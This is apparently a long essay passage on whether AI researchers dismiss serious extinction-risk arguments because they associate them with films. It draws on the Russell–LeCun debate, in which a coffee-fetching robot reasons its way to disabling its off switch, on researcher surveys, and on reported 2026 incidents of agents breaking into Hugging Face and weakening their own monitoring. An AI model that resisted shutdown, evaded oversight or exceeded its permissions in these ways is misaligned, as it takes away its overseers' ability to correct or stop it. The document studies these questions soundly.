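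Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and they argue that it doesn't supply the goal. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured those that survived and reproduced. Zador and LeCun conclude that AI systems, which did not evolve that way, have no such instinct and can serve whatever goals people give them. As evidence that intelligence and dominance don't always go together, they mention that orangutans are very intelligent but live mostly alone, and that female Asian elephants cooperate in groups without a clear hierarchy.

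This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a clever enough machine will naturally want to rule. Russell accepts the definition too, and his argument relies on it, because if intelligence doesn't supply goals, a very intelligent machine could have a goal as narrow as fetching coffee. But a machine without a survival instinct could still have a reason to survive. It might protect itself because it can't finish its task otherwise, a possibility Zador and LeCun did not discuss. They concluded that even in the worst case, "the robots will remain under our command".

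The researchers expected that people would almost certainly turn AI into weapons, and they cited a study predicting that it could displace 47% of American jobs in the long run. They also worried about failures in systems that lives depend on. Like the nanoscientists who worried about nanoparticles, they took several risks seriously but rejected the one that resembled *The Terminator*.

### The robot that fetches coffee

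LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and other researchers discussed it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves that discussion. Elliot Olds, the first to comment, pointed out that power and survival help with almost any ultimate goal. An AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being switched off, because it earns nothing while off. Olds added that he had never seen LeCun address this point directly.

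Russell then described a toy version of the problem as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent moves between states and chooses actions to collect as much reward as it can. Here the agent is a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person may switch the robot off before it reaches the coffee, and the robot has a button that switches off the person.

Let the coffee be worth 1, and let *p* be the probability that the person switches the robot off. The robot's expected reward is

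leaving the person alone: 1 − *p*

pressing the button: 1

Pressing is better whenever *p* is above zero, even if it is one in a million. Russell stressed that the robot feels no hatred and has no built-in survival instinct. The result follows from the reward alone, which contradicts the idea that a machine would protect itself only if it had an evolved instinct to do so.

Zador objected that real robots are not all-powerful. If a robot attacks someone, other people may retaliate, or they may have built guard robots to stop it. Suppose that pressing the button leads to failure with probability *r*. The reward for pressing is then 1 − *r*, and the robot presses only if *r* is smaller than *p*, its risk of being switched off. If that risk were 1% and attacking people carried a 5% risk of failure, the robot would leave them alone. Zador compared killing people to solving *X* + *Y* = 4 with 642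 and −638, a valid but unlikely solution.

LeCun's main objection was that nobody would write such an objective without a safeguard. If the designers subtract a penalty *L* for harming a person, pressing is worthwhile only if

*r* + *L* < *p*

Since *p* cannot exceed 1, a penalty of 1 or more always prevents the attack. So LeCun was right that one simple term fixes Russell's example. He compared the worry to saying that cars without brakes would kill people, and asked why anyone would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes.

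But the penalty applies only to the specified action. Zador himself suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch without hurting anyone. The robot would then incur no penalty for harm, so it would do this whenever the risk of failing was smaller than *p*. Russell replied that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid. The designers could add a penalty for force fields, and then for each new method the robot found. Richard Mallah, another participant, thought there were too many such exceptions to list and that companies would rush to sell their systems before getting them right.

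LeCun had four more replies. First, a robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee. This is true of tasks that end, but not of Olds's stock trader. Second, designers could make it possible to add terms to the objective later. Third, physics limits even a superintelligent machine, and something much less intelligent can kill it, as a virus can kill a person. Fourth, people could build a second machine specialised in neutralising the first, and LeCun asserted that it would win every time if both had similar computing power. His only support for this was the general claim that specialised machines beat general ones.

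### Where they still disagreed

LeCun understood the argument, which he summed up as "a robot can't fetch you coffee if it's dead." He objected to a specific premise, that people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would give it a foolish objective with no safeguards. He therefore rejected the argument on its merits, if the test is stating it fairly and naming the false premise.

LeCun also knew the argument before he wrote the article. In the thread he quoted a Vanity Fair piece in which Russell complained that people had explained the point to LeCun "in very simple terms". The article answered the cruder argument even though LeCun had an answer to the better one. He and Zador may have been writing for readers who had seen the film and never heard of Russell. LeCun also worked for a company that builds AI, and a reassuring article suited its interests. Both explanations are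 possible even if years of rebuttal had not damaged his judgment.

Zador's comments give the hypothesis a little more support. After Russell had explained that his argument does not involve emotions, Zador still called a focus on "killer robots that dominate or step on humans" a distraction from more serious issues. He seems to have kept thinking of the argument in the film's terms. But in the same comment he agreed that the alignment problem was important and unsolved, and allowed that killer robots might stand for all the technology's frightening possibilities.

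Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, asked LeCun to respond to Russell and then summarised both sides. He thought they mainly disagreed about whether people could handle misaligned values, and guessed that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of success while Russell would not. With about 8 billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction amounts to 8 million expected deaths, so two people could agree on the probability and still disagree about how much to worry.

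LeCun and Russell also drew opposite conclusions from Facebook. LeCun said that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as proof of his point, since a capable company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun found it unremarkable, because people had noticed the bad effects and changed the objective. Facebook did choose a wrong objective and did correct it, but the example doesn't show what would happen with a machine that anticipates the correction. Such a machine would have a reason to prevent the change if the new objective meant less of the reward it currently seeks, by the same calculation as in the coffee example.

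Near the end, LeCun said he thought everyone accepted that nobody can predict all the effects of a fixed set of incentives, and that people must therefore be able to update objectives and must do so when something goes wrong. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that people could not change. Bengio answered that as systems become more powerful, they get better at exploiting a flawed objective and their mistakes do more harm, which leaves less time to react.

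LeCun also thought the discussion was premature. He said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous one, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". A later assessment, *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, found that the participants had not significantly changed their minds.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies analogy and abstraction, answered Russell's book a few weeks after this exchange. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, Mitchell (2019) described machines "catastrophically misinterpreting human desires" as a frequent trope in science fiction and gave the book as a recent example of the same fear. That trope is the serious argument, or close to it, so she had not mistaken Russell for someone worried about evil robots. But she introduced his argument as something familiar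 from stories, which could make readers trust it less before they had heard it. She mainly disputed a premise, objecting that discussions of superhuman AI rest on flawed intuitions about the nature of intelligence.

### Bengio's explanation of his earlier view

By 2023 Bengio had become one of the best-known researchers warning about AI. *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, which he wrote that August, describes how this happened. He had read Russell's book before it came out in 2019 and understood the argument intellectually, but he still believed AI research was on a good course because he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them.

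When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Yoshua Bengio first looked for its failures. Within a month or two he was impressed, and he came to think the best systems were essentially passing the Turing test. He now put human-level AI 5 to 20 years away, with 90% confidence. He also gave a less flattering reason for his earlier view. He had built his career on the idea that his work was good for humanity, and he had been "somehow looking the other way". He thought other researchers might also prefer reassuring arguments to the painful idea that they had contributed to something destructive.

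Bengio's two explanations are distance and self-image, and he doesn't mention discounting serious arguments because he had grown tired of film plots. But there is some evidence that he once attributed the worry about AI to such plots. David Krueger, a master's student of Bengio's at the time, recalls in *Diary of a Doomer* that after *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Bengio said the reports of concern arose because "people read too much science fiction". Bengio also went on Radio Canada to play down the concerns, and sent the broadcast to his research group's mailing list. Krueger remembers him arguing that whales have bigger brains than humans but are not superintelligent.

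Krueger disagreed with him then and has campaigned on the issue since, so his recollection may be selective too. But he reproduces a long email he wrote at the time, which quoted a technical passage about systems that would avoid being switched off. The email started a discussion of 66 replies, 11 of them from Bengio. Krueger believes researchers engaged with the subject only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public. If he is right, rebutting the popular story led some researchers towards the serious argument, the opposite of what the carry-over hypothesis predicts.

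Bengio's comments in 2019 are better evidence of his views at the time than anyone's later recollections. He stated Russell's argument fairly, pressed LeCun to answer it, and said that such machines were "not for tomorrow", which matches what he later wrote about how far off they had seemed. Whatever effect his earlier rebuttals had on him, they did not stop him from giving the argument a fair hearing about five years later.

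Bengio's account of his own motives is harder to check. People who have changed their minds tend to attribute the old view to bias and the new one to evidence, and he warned that biases probably still affected his thinking. He is also only one person, and he wrote about his reasons because he had changed his mind. LeCun knew the same argument in 2019 and still disagreed with it. An account from a researcher who reconsidered the risk in 2023 and remained unconvinced would be just as useful.

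In *Facing AI extinction*, a comment piece for New Scientist, Krueger gave a more general explanation. He wrote that after several cycles of hype, most AI researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and had narrowed their ambitions to specific tasks. When outsiders raised the concerns again, researchers hastily attributed them to ignorance and science fiction. This is close to the carry-over hypothesis, but Krueger added that researchers often did not know the arguments themselves, which could explain the dismissal even if past rebuttals had no effect.

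### Sceptics who accept superintelligence for the sake of argument

Some sceptics address much more of the serious argument than Ng did. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay for Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues began with the "well-known Hollywood plotline" of AI threatening extinction. They then assumed, for the sake of argument, that somebody had built a machine better than people at almost any cognitive task, and asked how it could kill everyone.

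They argued that species have driven others extinct by competing for resources, hunting them, or changing their environment, and that AI can do none of these alone. People supply its electricity and chips. A superintelligent machine would know this and would have a reason to keep people alive, unless machines had taken over mining, shipping, power generation and chip manufacture. Automating all of that would take a long time, and people could stop at each major step. The same holds for weapons, because a government would first have to give AI control of them.

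This argument accepts that a machine would pursue its own survival, but says it would need people to survive. It is a real answer to instrumental convergence. Its weakest part is its treatment of manipulation. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that a machine might persuade people to build power plants or deploy weapons for it, and recommend teaching people to recognise manipulation, as companies now do with phishing emails. That might work against a human swindler, but they had assumed a machine better than people at almost everything.

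Richards and colleagues also compare concern about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely it is. The comparison works against someone who would spend any amount to avoid a minute risk, but not against someone who thinks the risk is substantial, and the dispute is about whether it is. They don't want research on the risk to stop, but they deny that it deserves the same priority as pandemics or nuclear war.

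In *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstructed three sceptical arguments from newspapers, blogs and interviews as numbered premises. One is the checkpoints argument, which they take partly from the Noema essay. They think checkpoints after superintelligence arrives are unpromising, because it could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks and copy itself to other computers. The best checkpoint is the decision whether to build it, but this requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and cooperate in not building it. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

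Swoboda and colleagues' reply to the later checkpoints depends on what intelligence can achieve without hands or factories. They define superintelligence as greatly exceeding people in virtually all domains, and infer that it would find a way to get what it needs. Richards and colleagues could accept the definition and still doubt the inference, because building a chip factory takes more than good planning. On this point the sceptics have a stronger case than Swoboda and colleagues allow.

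The argument from human frailty holds that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as recklessness and greed, so it is enough to work on those failings. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if "frailty" means particular failings, some disasters might happen without it, for example when separate groups each do something reasonable and the combination is dangerous. If it covers every decision that leads to a disaster, they argue, the advice to reduce frailty is empty until someone studies how the disasters could happen.

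According to the distraction argument, talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms, such as biased algorithms and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for this. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than talk of extinction does. Lawmakers also kept working on current problems, such as deepfakes in California. Even if the distraction were real, it would be a reason to talk less about extinction and wouldn't settle whether the danger exists, so a researcher who calls the subject a distraction hasn't necessarily judged the serious argument.

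One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, and the paper finds all three arguments inadequate. But it also points out that scholars had rarely set out the sceptical case rigorously, so most people met it in interviews and opinion pieces. Those who warn about AI could conclude from a few remarks about Mars that no good objection exists, the same mistake made by practitioners who judge the case for risk by films about AI.

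### How unlike the film is it?

People who take AI risk seriously also rebut the Terminator story. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers the subject, said in a 2021 podcast that it was ridiculous for the film's robots to develop "a deep loathing for humanity". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for many years, said in 2018 that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who illustrate every article with the Terminator.

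skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who claims no expertise, collected these remarks and argued that they get the plot wrong. Skynet doesn't hate anyone and attacks people only to protect itself. HAL attacks the crew because they discuss disconnecting it, which it thinks would endanger the mission. Both stories resemble instrumental convergence, and HAL's is nearly Russell's coffee robot with a spaceship.

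The resemblance isn't complete, since the film never explains why Skynet wants to survive. But the complaint still applies to Zador and LeCun. They described the idea behind these films as the belief that a sufficiently intelligent computer "will do whatever it must to survive", and answered that machines lack a survival instinct. HAL, at least, doesn't need one to try to survive. So their reply fails against Russell and against one of the films they mentioned, which is less crude than the caricature they rebutted.

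Saying that the real worry is nothing like the film can also misdescribe what serious people think. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, outlined a scenario in which AI systems seek influence and eventually cause a catastrophe. Vox covered it in an article headlined "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier", and took "influence" to mean persuading people. Christiano replied that he had meant control over resources in general, and that control of the military was a central example. A practitioner who relied on the article would have judged a milder scenario than the one Christiano meant.

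The carry-over hypothesis relies on a sharp division between caricature and serious argument, and that division is weaker if the two share a plot. Some practitioners who dismiss both may then be consistent, because they reject a premise that both contain. A shared plot also means that advocates who distance themselves from *The Terminator* may teach colleagues that any scenario with armed machines is silly.

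### What practitioners encounter in 2026

When LeCun wrote in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous, researchers could learn about machines escaping control only from fiction, thought experiments and a small technical literature. By late 2026, they could also study real incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. The incident was much closer to the coffee robot example than to an army of machines that regard people as enemies.

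Some incidents also bear on LeCun's comparison with brakes. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that agents had twice taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. The designers had included brakes, and the agents weakened them anyway. But these cases don't show that people were unable to stop the agents or change their objectives, which was the point on which LeCun and Russell finally disagreed.

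AI researchers now give these warnings too. In University Affairs' *'We haven't yet had an AI Hiroshima'*, Bengio makes an argument he once asked LeCun to answer, that the best course for a system trying to maximise its rewards is "to take control of its environment". In October 2025 he said his concern about extinction had not diminished, according to Slashdot's *A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction*. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) reported that Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

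Researchers in 2026 can no longer say, as the 2009 panelists could, that the warnings come from outside AI. The hypothesis's first claim, that practitioners mostly encounter caricatures, is therefore harder to defend now than when Ng made his remarks about Mars. But the caricatures persist, and the incidents may produce new ones. A researcher could correctly tell a reporter that the Hugging Face agents were not conscious and did not hate anyone, without explaining why the agents acted as they did.

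## What surveys of AI researchers show

Reporters call Ng, LeCun and Bengio because they are famous, so their answers may not represent the field. Most AI researchers never publish an opinion about the Terminator, but thousands have answered surveys. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has asked researchers what they think of other people's worries and of Russell's argument. Most have agreed that Russell identified an important problem. In 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked a different set of researchers to name the one thing that worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams asked very different questions.

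### Misunderstandings and a serious argument

In a 2016 poll, Oren Etzioni asked AI researchers only for a date. The same year, Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, with Allan Dafoe and others, ran a much broader survey of machine-learning researchers. They asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to "misunderstandings of AI research", with five possible answers ranging from "almost entirely" to "hardly at all". AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that most of the 118 people who answered thought the concerns rested largely on misunderstandings.

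Seventy-four respondents then wrote what they thought the most important misunderstandings were. Only seven said that fiction had too much influence. Six said that people expect AI to be human-like or sentient, five said that people think it will go outside its programming, and five blamed poor reporting. Complaints about forecasts were more common, with 32 mentions, although one answer could count under more than one heading. Researchers wrote that people overestimate current systems, underestimate how far away general AI is, or don't see how hard open-ended tasks are.

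When researchers in 2016 thought about misguided worry, they thought more often of a bad forecast than of Skynet. But wrongly attributing a forecast to someone can also turn a serious argument into a caricature. Grace (2017) suspected that many AI researchers take it for granted that nobody should worry about a danger decades before it arrives, and so assume that anyone who is worried expects dangerous AI soon. She called this a weak impression, and she counted herself among the worried people whom researchers might be misreading.

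In the same survey, some participants answered a question about Russell's argument after reading a passage from his 2014 piece. The passage begins by stating that the main concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions. It then sets out his argument about flawed objectives and instrumental convergence, and ends with King Midas. Two thirds of those who read it said it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance. A third thought working on this problem was at least as valuable as working on other problems in AI.

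If rebutting caricatures had made researchers dismiss every argument that AI is dangerous, most of them should have dismissed this one. The result is therefore evidence against a blanket discount. It is weaker evidence against researchers discounting arguments because they resemble the caricature, since the passage made this argument unusually easy to accept. A respected colleague wrote it in the field's own vocabulary and set the caricature aside in his opening sentence. The same argument in a newspaper, under a picture of a metal skull, would lack these advantages.

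Calling the problem "moderately important" is also mild agreement. Flawed objectives cause ordinary failures too, such as Facebook's when it maximised clicks. A researcher could endorse the passage with those failures in mind and still think the risk of extinction is close to zero.

AI Impacts gave each participant a random subset of the questions, so only some people answered both the question about misunderstandings and the one about Russell's argument. The overall results therefore don't show that the same people blamed public worry on misunderstandings and took Russell seriously. The question about misunderstandings was also very broad. Grace pointed out that "people's concerns" covered both Russell's worry about objectives that leave out variables and reporters' worries about "killer sex robots", which probably rest on different errors, if they are errors. A respondent who blamed misunderstandings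 may have had only the reporters' worries in mind.

### The same questions in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts asked both questions again in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023. It received 738 responses in 2022 from authors at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 2,778 in 2023 from authors at six conferences and journals. The figures for Russell's problem come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

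| Does Russell's argument point at an important problem? | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| No, not a real problem | 4% | 5% |
| No, not an important problem | 14% | 9% |
| Yes, moderately important | 24% | 32% |
| Yes, very important | 37% | 41% |
| Yes, among the most important in the field | 21% | 13% |

The share of surveyed AI researchers who thought the problem at least moderately important rose from two thirds in 2016 to 82% in 2022 and 86% in 2023. A smaller share chose the strongest answer in 2023 than in 2022, so answers moved towards the middle of the scale from both ends.

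Researchers' opinions of public concern about AI hardly changed between 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that 59% of researchers in 2022 attributed people's concerns almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings, compared with 55% in 2023. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and two open letters about AI's dangers were widely publicized. Researchers probably had to answer more crude questions in 2023 than ever before, but they did not become more dismissive of Russell's problem. This is only rough evidence, because the same publicity also brought the serious argument to people who had never heard it.

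Because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, each group of respondents should resemble the participants as a whole. That makes it possible to work out a minimum for the number who held both views, even without knowing who answered both questions. In 2023, 55% blamed misunderstandings and 86% accepted Russell's problem as at least moderately important. If these two groups overlapped as little as they possibly could, the share in both would be

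0.55 + 0.86 − 1 = 0.41

So at least 41% of researchers, give or take a few points for sampling error, thought both that public concern came largely from misunderstandings and that Russell had found an important problem. The 2022 answers give the same minimum. About three quarters or more of the researchers who blamed misunderstandings therefore still accepted the serious argument to some degree. The calculation is much less informative about strong agreement. Only 54% called the problem at least very important, so the minimum share of researchers who did so and also blamed misunderstandings is 9%.

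The surveys may also contain a small experiment on the carry-over hypothesis. In the 2022 questionnaire, the question about misunderstandings came in the fourth of seven parts and Russell's passage in the sixth. Some participants were asked what worried people get wrong, then read a careful version of the worry a few minutes later. Others read Russell's passage without having been asked about misunderstandings. If listing other people's errors makes researchers harsher, those who did so should have rated Russell's problem lower than those who were not asked. Anyone could check this using the anonymised answers that AI Impacts has published. A null result would not rule out a slower effect, since a few minutes of writing is far less exposure than a career of interviews.

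### Years in the field and the fear of power-seeking

The most important information missing from AI Impacts' survey is how often researchers had answered questions from the public. Time in the field is a crude substitute, because people who have worked on AI for longer have had more occasions to rebut film portrayals of it. In 2023, 58% of all participants gave at least a 5% chance that human-level AI would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction. The figure was 51% among those with at least ten years in their current field and 48% among those with at least twenty.

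Carry-over predicts a difference in this direction, but there are other explanations. Researchers with twenty years in the field have lived through more failed promises about AI, and they learned the subject when human-level machines seemed much further away. Among researchers with more than 10,000 citations, however, 56% gave at least a 5% chance, almost the same as everyone else. Reporters are presumably more likely to call these researchers, so if public rebuttal had a large effect, we would expect to see more of it in this group.

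Shorter forecasts can explain some of the change in researchers' views. In 2016 the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. The 45 years fell to 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Meanwhile, the share who thought Russell's problem at least as valuable to work on as other AI problems rose from a third to 60% and then to 70%. But most of that rise came between 2016 and 2022, when the forecast shortened by eight years. The share rose only ten points in the next year, when the forecast shortened by thirteen. Something besides the forecast must have changed researchers' minds before ChatGPT appeared.

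Researchers were less convinced by the part of the argument about AI systems seeking power. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, preprint) reports that 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait that the median researcher thought less likely than not.

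Finding unexpected ways to achieve a goal is close to Russell's point about flawed objectives, while attaining power is close to instrumental convergence. Researchers may have judged the two claims separately and found the second less plausible, as LeCun did. But power-seeking is also the part of the argument that most resembles *The Terminator*, so researchers may instead have discounted this part because they rejected the caricature. The survey can't distinguish the two explanations because it didn't collect respondents' reasons.

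A further survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, followed in 2024. Its subtitle sums up their views as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". That doesn't sound like a field growing more dismissive, although the phrase is not about Russell's problem in particular.

### One main worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people who had recently posted papers on AI to a large preprint server. The team thought earlier surveys had forced researchers to make predictions, and wanted to hear what they would say in their own words. It ran the survey in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses from 92 countries. The central question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer.

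The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories and allowed up to three categories for each answer. No worry dominated.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

One researcher who worried about malicious use was concerned about people using AI for their own benefit, not about a superintelligent machine going rogue in a "HAL9000-like or SkyNet-like scenario". The AI this researcher had in mind was much less intelligent. Another, whose answer the team classified under hype, complained that people overhype AI or see it as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie", and thought the public should understand AI roughly as well as it understands washing machines.

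These two researchers brought up science fiction unprompted, in answer to a question about AI in general. That fits the claim that rebutting caricatures leaves experts with a stock reply. But the answer about HAL and Skynet doesn't show how that researcher would respond to Russell, whose argument also differs from those films. The team published the answer as an example and did not count how many other researchers mentioned fiction.

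Three times as many answers mentioned public misunderstanding or hype as mentioned existential risk, assuming few mentioned both misunderstanding and hype. Not all of these answers express contempt for people who fear AI. The team's example of public misunderstanding comes from a researcher who worried that people fail to recognise current AI as "a fancy description of various statistical methods". A researcher with that worry thinks the public trusts AI too much, which is nearly the opposite of complaining that the public fears it.

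The 3% figure has had more attention than any other result in the survey. O'Donovan and colleagues present it as a corrective to the emphasis on long-term, speculative risks. It does show that extinction is not the first worry of most AI researchers, but not that they reject the argument that AI could cause it, because respondents reported only their top worry. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction later this century, and who is certain that AI is already spreading false information, could sensibly answer "misinformation". The team would then record no concern about extinction.

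The AI Impacts surveys show that many researchers consider Russell's problem important but worry more about other harms from AI. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 researchers how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion, dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, and authoritarian control. In the same survey, 86% agreed that Russell's problem was at least moderately important. Misinformation and malicious use also ranked high among the worries in the UCL survey.

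The UCL team counted answers about alignment and control separately from answers about existential risk. Someone who wrote about AI making important decisions without anyone knowing whether it is "aligned with our interests" went under alignment and control. Russell's argument is about alignment, so the 3.4% leaves out some of the people closest to his view. Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledged in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" for this reason. Adding the two categories gives at most 7.4%, still a small minority.

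### Belief in AGI and the public's supposed ignorance

The UCL team also asked researchers whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most tasks, is inevitable; 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and the rest took neither side. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second.

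The simplest explanation is that people who doubt AGI will arrive reject a premise of Russell's argument, which requires a machine that is general and very capable. Anyone who expects no such machine has little reason to worry about its objectives, and good reason to be annoyed by hype. If so, rejecting caricatures need not have led these researchers to discount the serious argument. But researchers who are tired of film plots could also become sceptical of AGI because it sounds like one. A survey that measured both opinions at the same time cannot show which came first. Even among those who expect AGI, 95% named some other worry, and this group was also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

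A more direct test would compare researchers by what they think of the public. The deficit model, which many GM scientists accepted, attributes public worry to a lack of knowledge. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report by the UCL team, reports that AI researchers "tend to have a 'deficit model' of the public", but its summary gives no figure. In the 2026 paper, O'Donovan and colleagues say they compared researchers' worries with five characteristics, including the deficit model. If researchers who accept that model were less likely to mention alignment or existential risk, that would give some support to carry-over. The team published differences by gender, employer and belief about AGI, but no result for the deficit model.

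In the survey, researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that members of the public worry too much about AI's risks, though the paper's text gives no overall percentage. This looks like self-interest, since companies have the most to lose from public alarm, although company researchers were no more likely than others to agree that most people don't understand the risks. Karanam reports that about 3% of respondents in both universities and industry named existential risk. This comparison is weak, because fewer than a quarter of the respondents worked outside universities and research organisations, and 3% of that group is only about 30 people.

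The public's worries may be less naive than researchers suppose. The UCL team compared its results with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. Given a list of possible harms, researchers and the public chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service. As with grey goo, the fears people reported were more ordinary than the caricature. However, a fixed list gives people little chance to mention killer robots, and the survey of the public covered only Britain, while the survey of researchers was international.

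Researchers and the public differed much more over benefits. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Many practitioners acknowledge the risks but are more optimistic than the public because they expect larger benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

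Researchers' views may have changed since the UCL team surveyed them. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* noted that the survey predates reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Researchers who doubted in mid-2024 that AGI would ever arrive have since had much new evidence to consider.

### The dispute over method

Each team has criticised the other's survey. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that AI Impacts, which they describe as focused on existential risk, treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They say that asking for the probability that AI causes human extinction hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are, and doesn't let people describe the risks in other terms.

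Several researchers had made similar complaints in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He objected that respondents had to assume for some of them that human-level AI would exist, and he doubted that most were analyzing the risks carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He thought the survey encouraged speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders who promote concern about existential risk.

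Van Erven's objection is strong against the questions about extinction, because respondents had to give a probability without being shown an argument. Their answers also depend on the wording in ways that make little sense. In 2023 the median researcher gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. A different group, asked about the same outcome but only as a result of people failing to control AI, gave a median of 10%, although the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. But the objection doesn't apply to the question about Russell's argument, which sets out premises and a mechanism. That question is much more useful for judging the carry-over hypothesis than the widely reported probabilities.

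In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Grace defended the surveys and criticised UCL's. She wrote that UCL had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for AI Impacts in 2023, that it reported no effort to measure who had failed to respond, and that it had excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues give UCL's response rate as 7.6%. UCL invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started the survey, 5,318 finished it and 4,260 were included in the analysis. Both rates are correct, because the 7.6% includes everyone who started and the 4% includes only those in the analysis. About 14% of the people AI Impacts contacted reached the end of its survey, between two and three times the share who finished UCL's.

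AI Impacts also did more to avoid attracting people who were already worried. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and it offered each participant $50, while UCL offered no payment. Grace found that people who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or a similar loss of power, so committed activists are unlikely to have produced the result. She acknowledged that AI safety researchers were probably keener to take part than others, and that a few people had stayed away because they disapproved.

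With so many people not answering, either survey could be misleading, but the bias would have to be very large to overturn the main findings. Suppose that researchers who accept Russell's problem were three times as likely to answer the 2023 survey as those who reject it. If *p* is the true share who accept it, the share among respondents would be

3*p* / (3*p* + 1 − *p*) = 0.86

which gives a *p* of about 67%. Two thirds of researchers would still think the problem at least moderately important. Similarly, if people who worry most about existential risk were only half as likely as others to answer UCL's survey, the true share would be about 6.6% instead of 3.4%.

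## AI researchers given the serious argument in interviews and readings

A survey records what researchers think at one moment, but the carry-over hypothesis also predicts how they will react to an argument. If researchers doubt the risk only because they don't know Russell's argument, a careful explanation should persuade them more than it would if carry-over caused their doubt. Since 2022, several people have explained the argument to AI researchers and recorded their reactions.

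### Ninety-seven conversations

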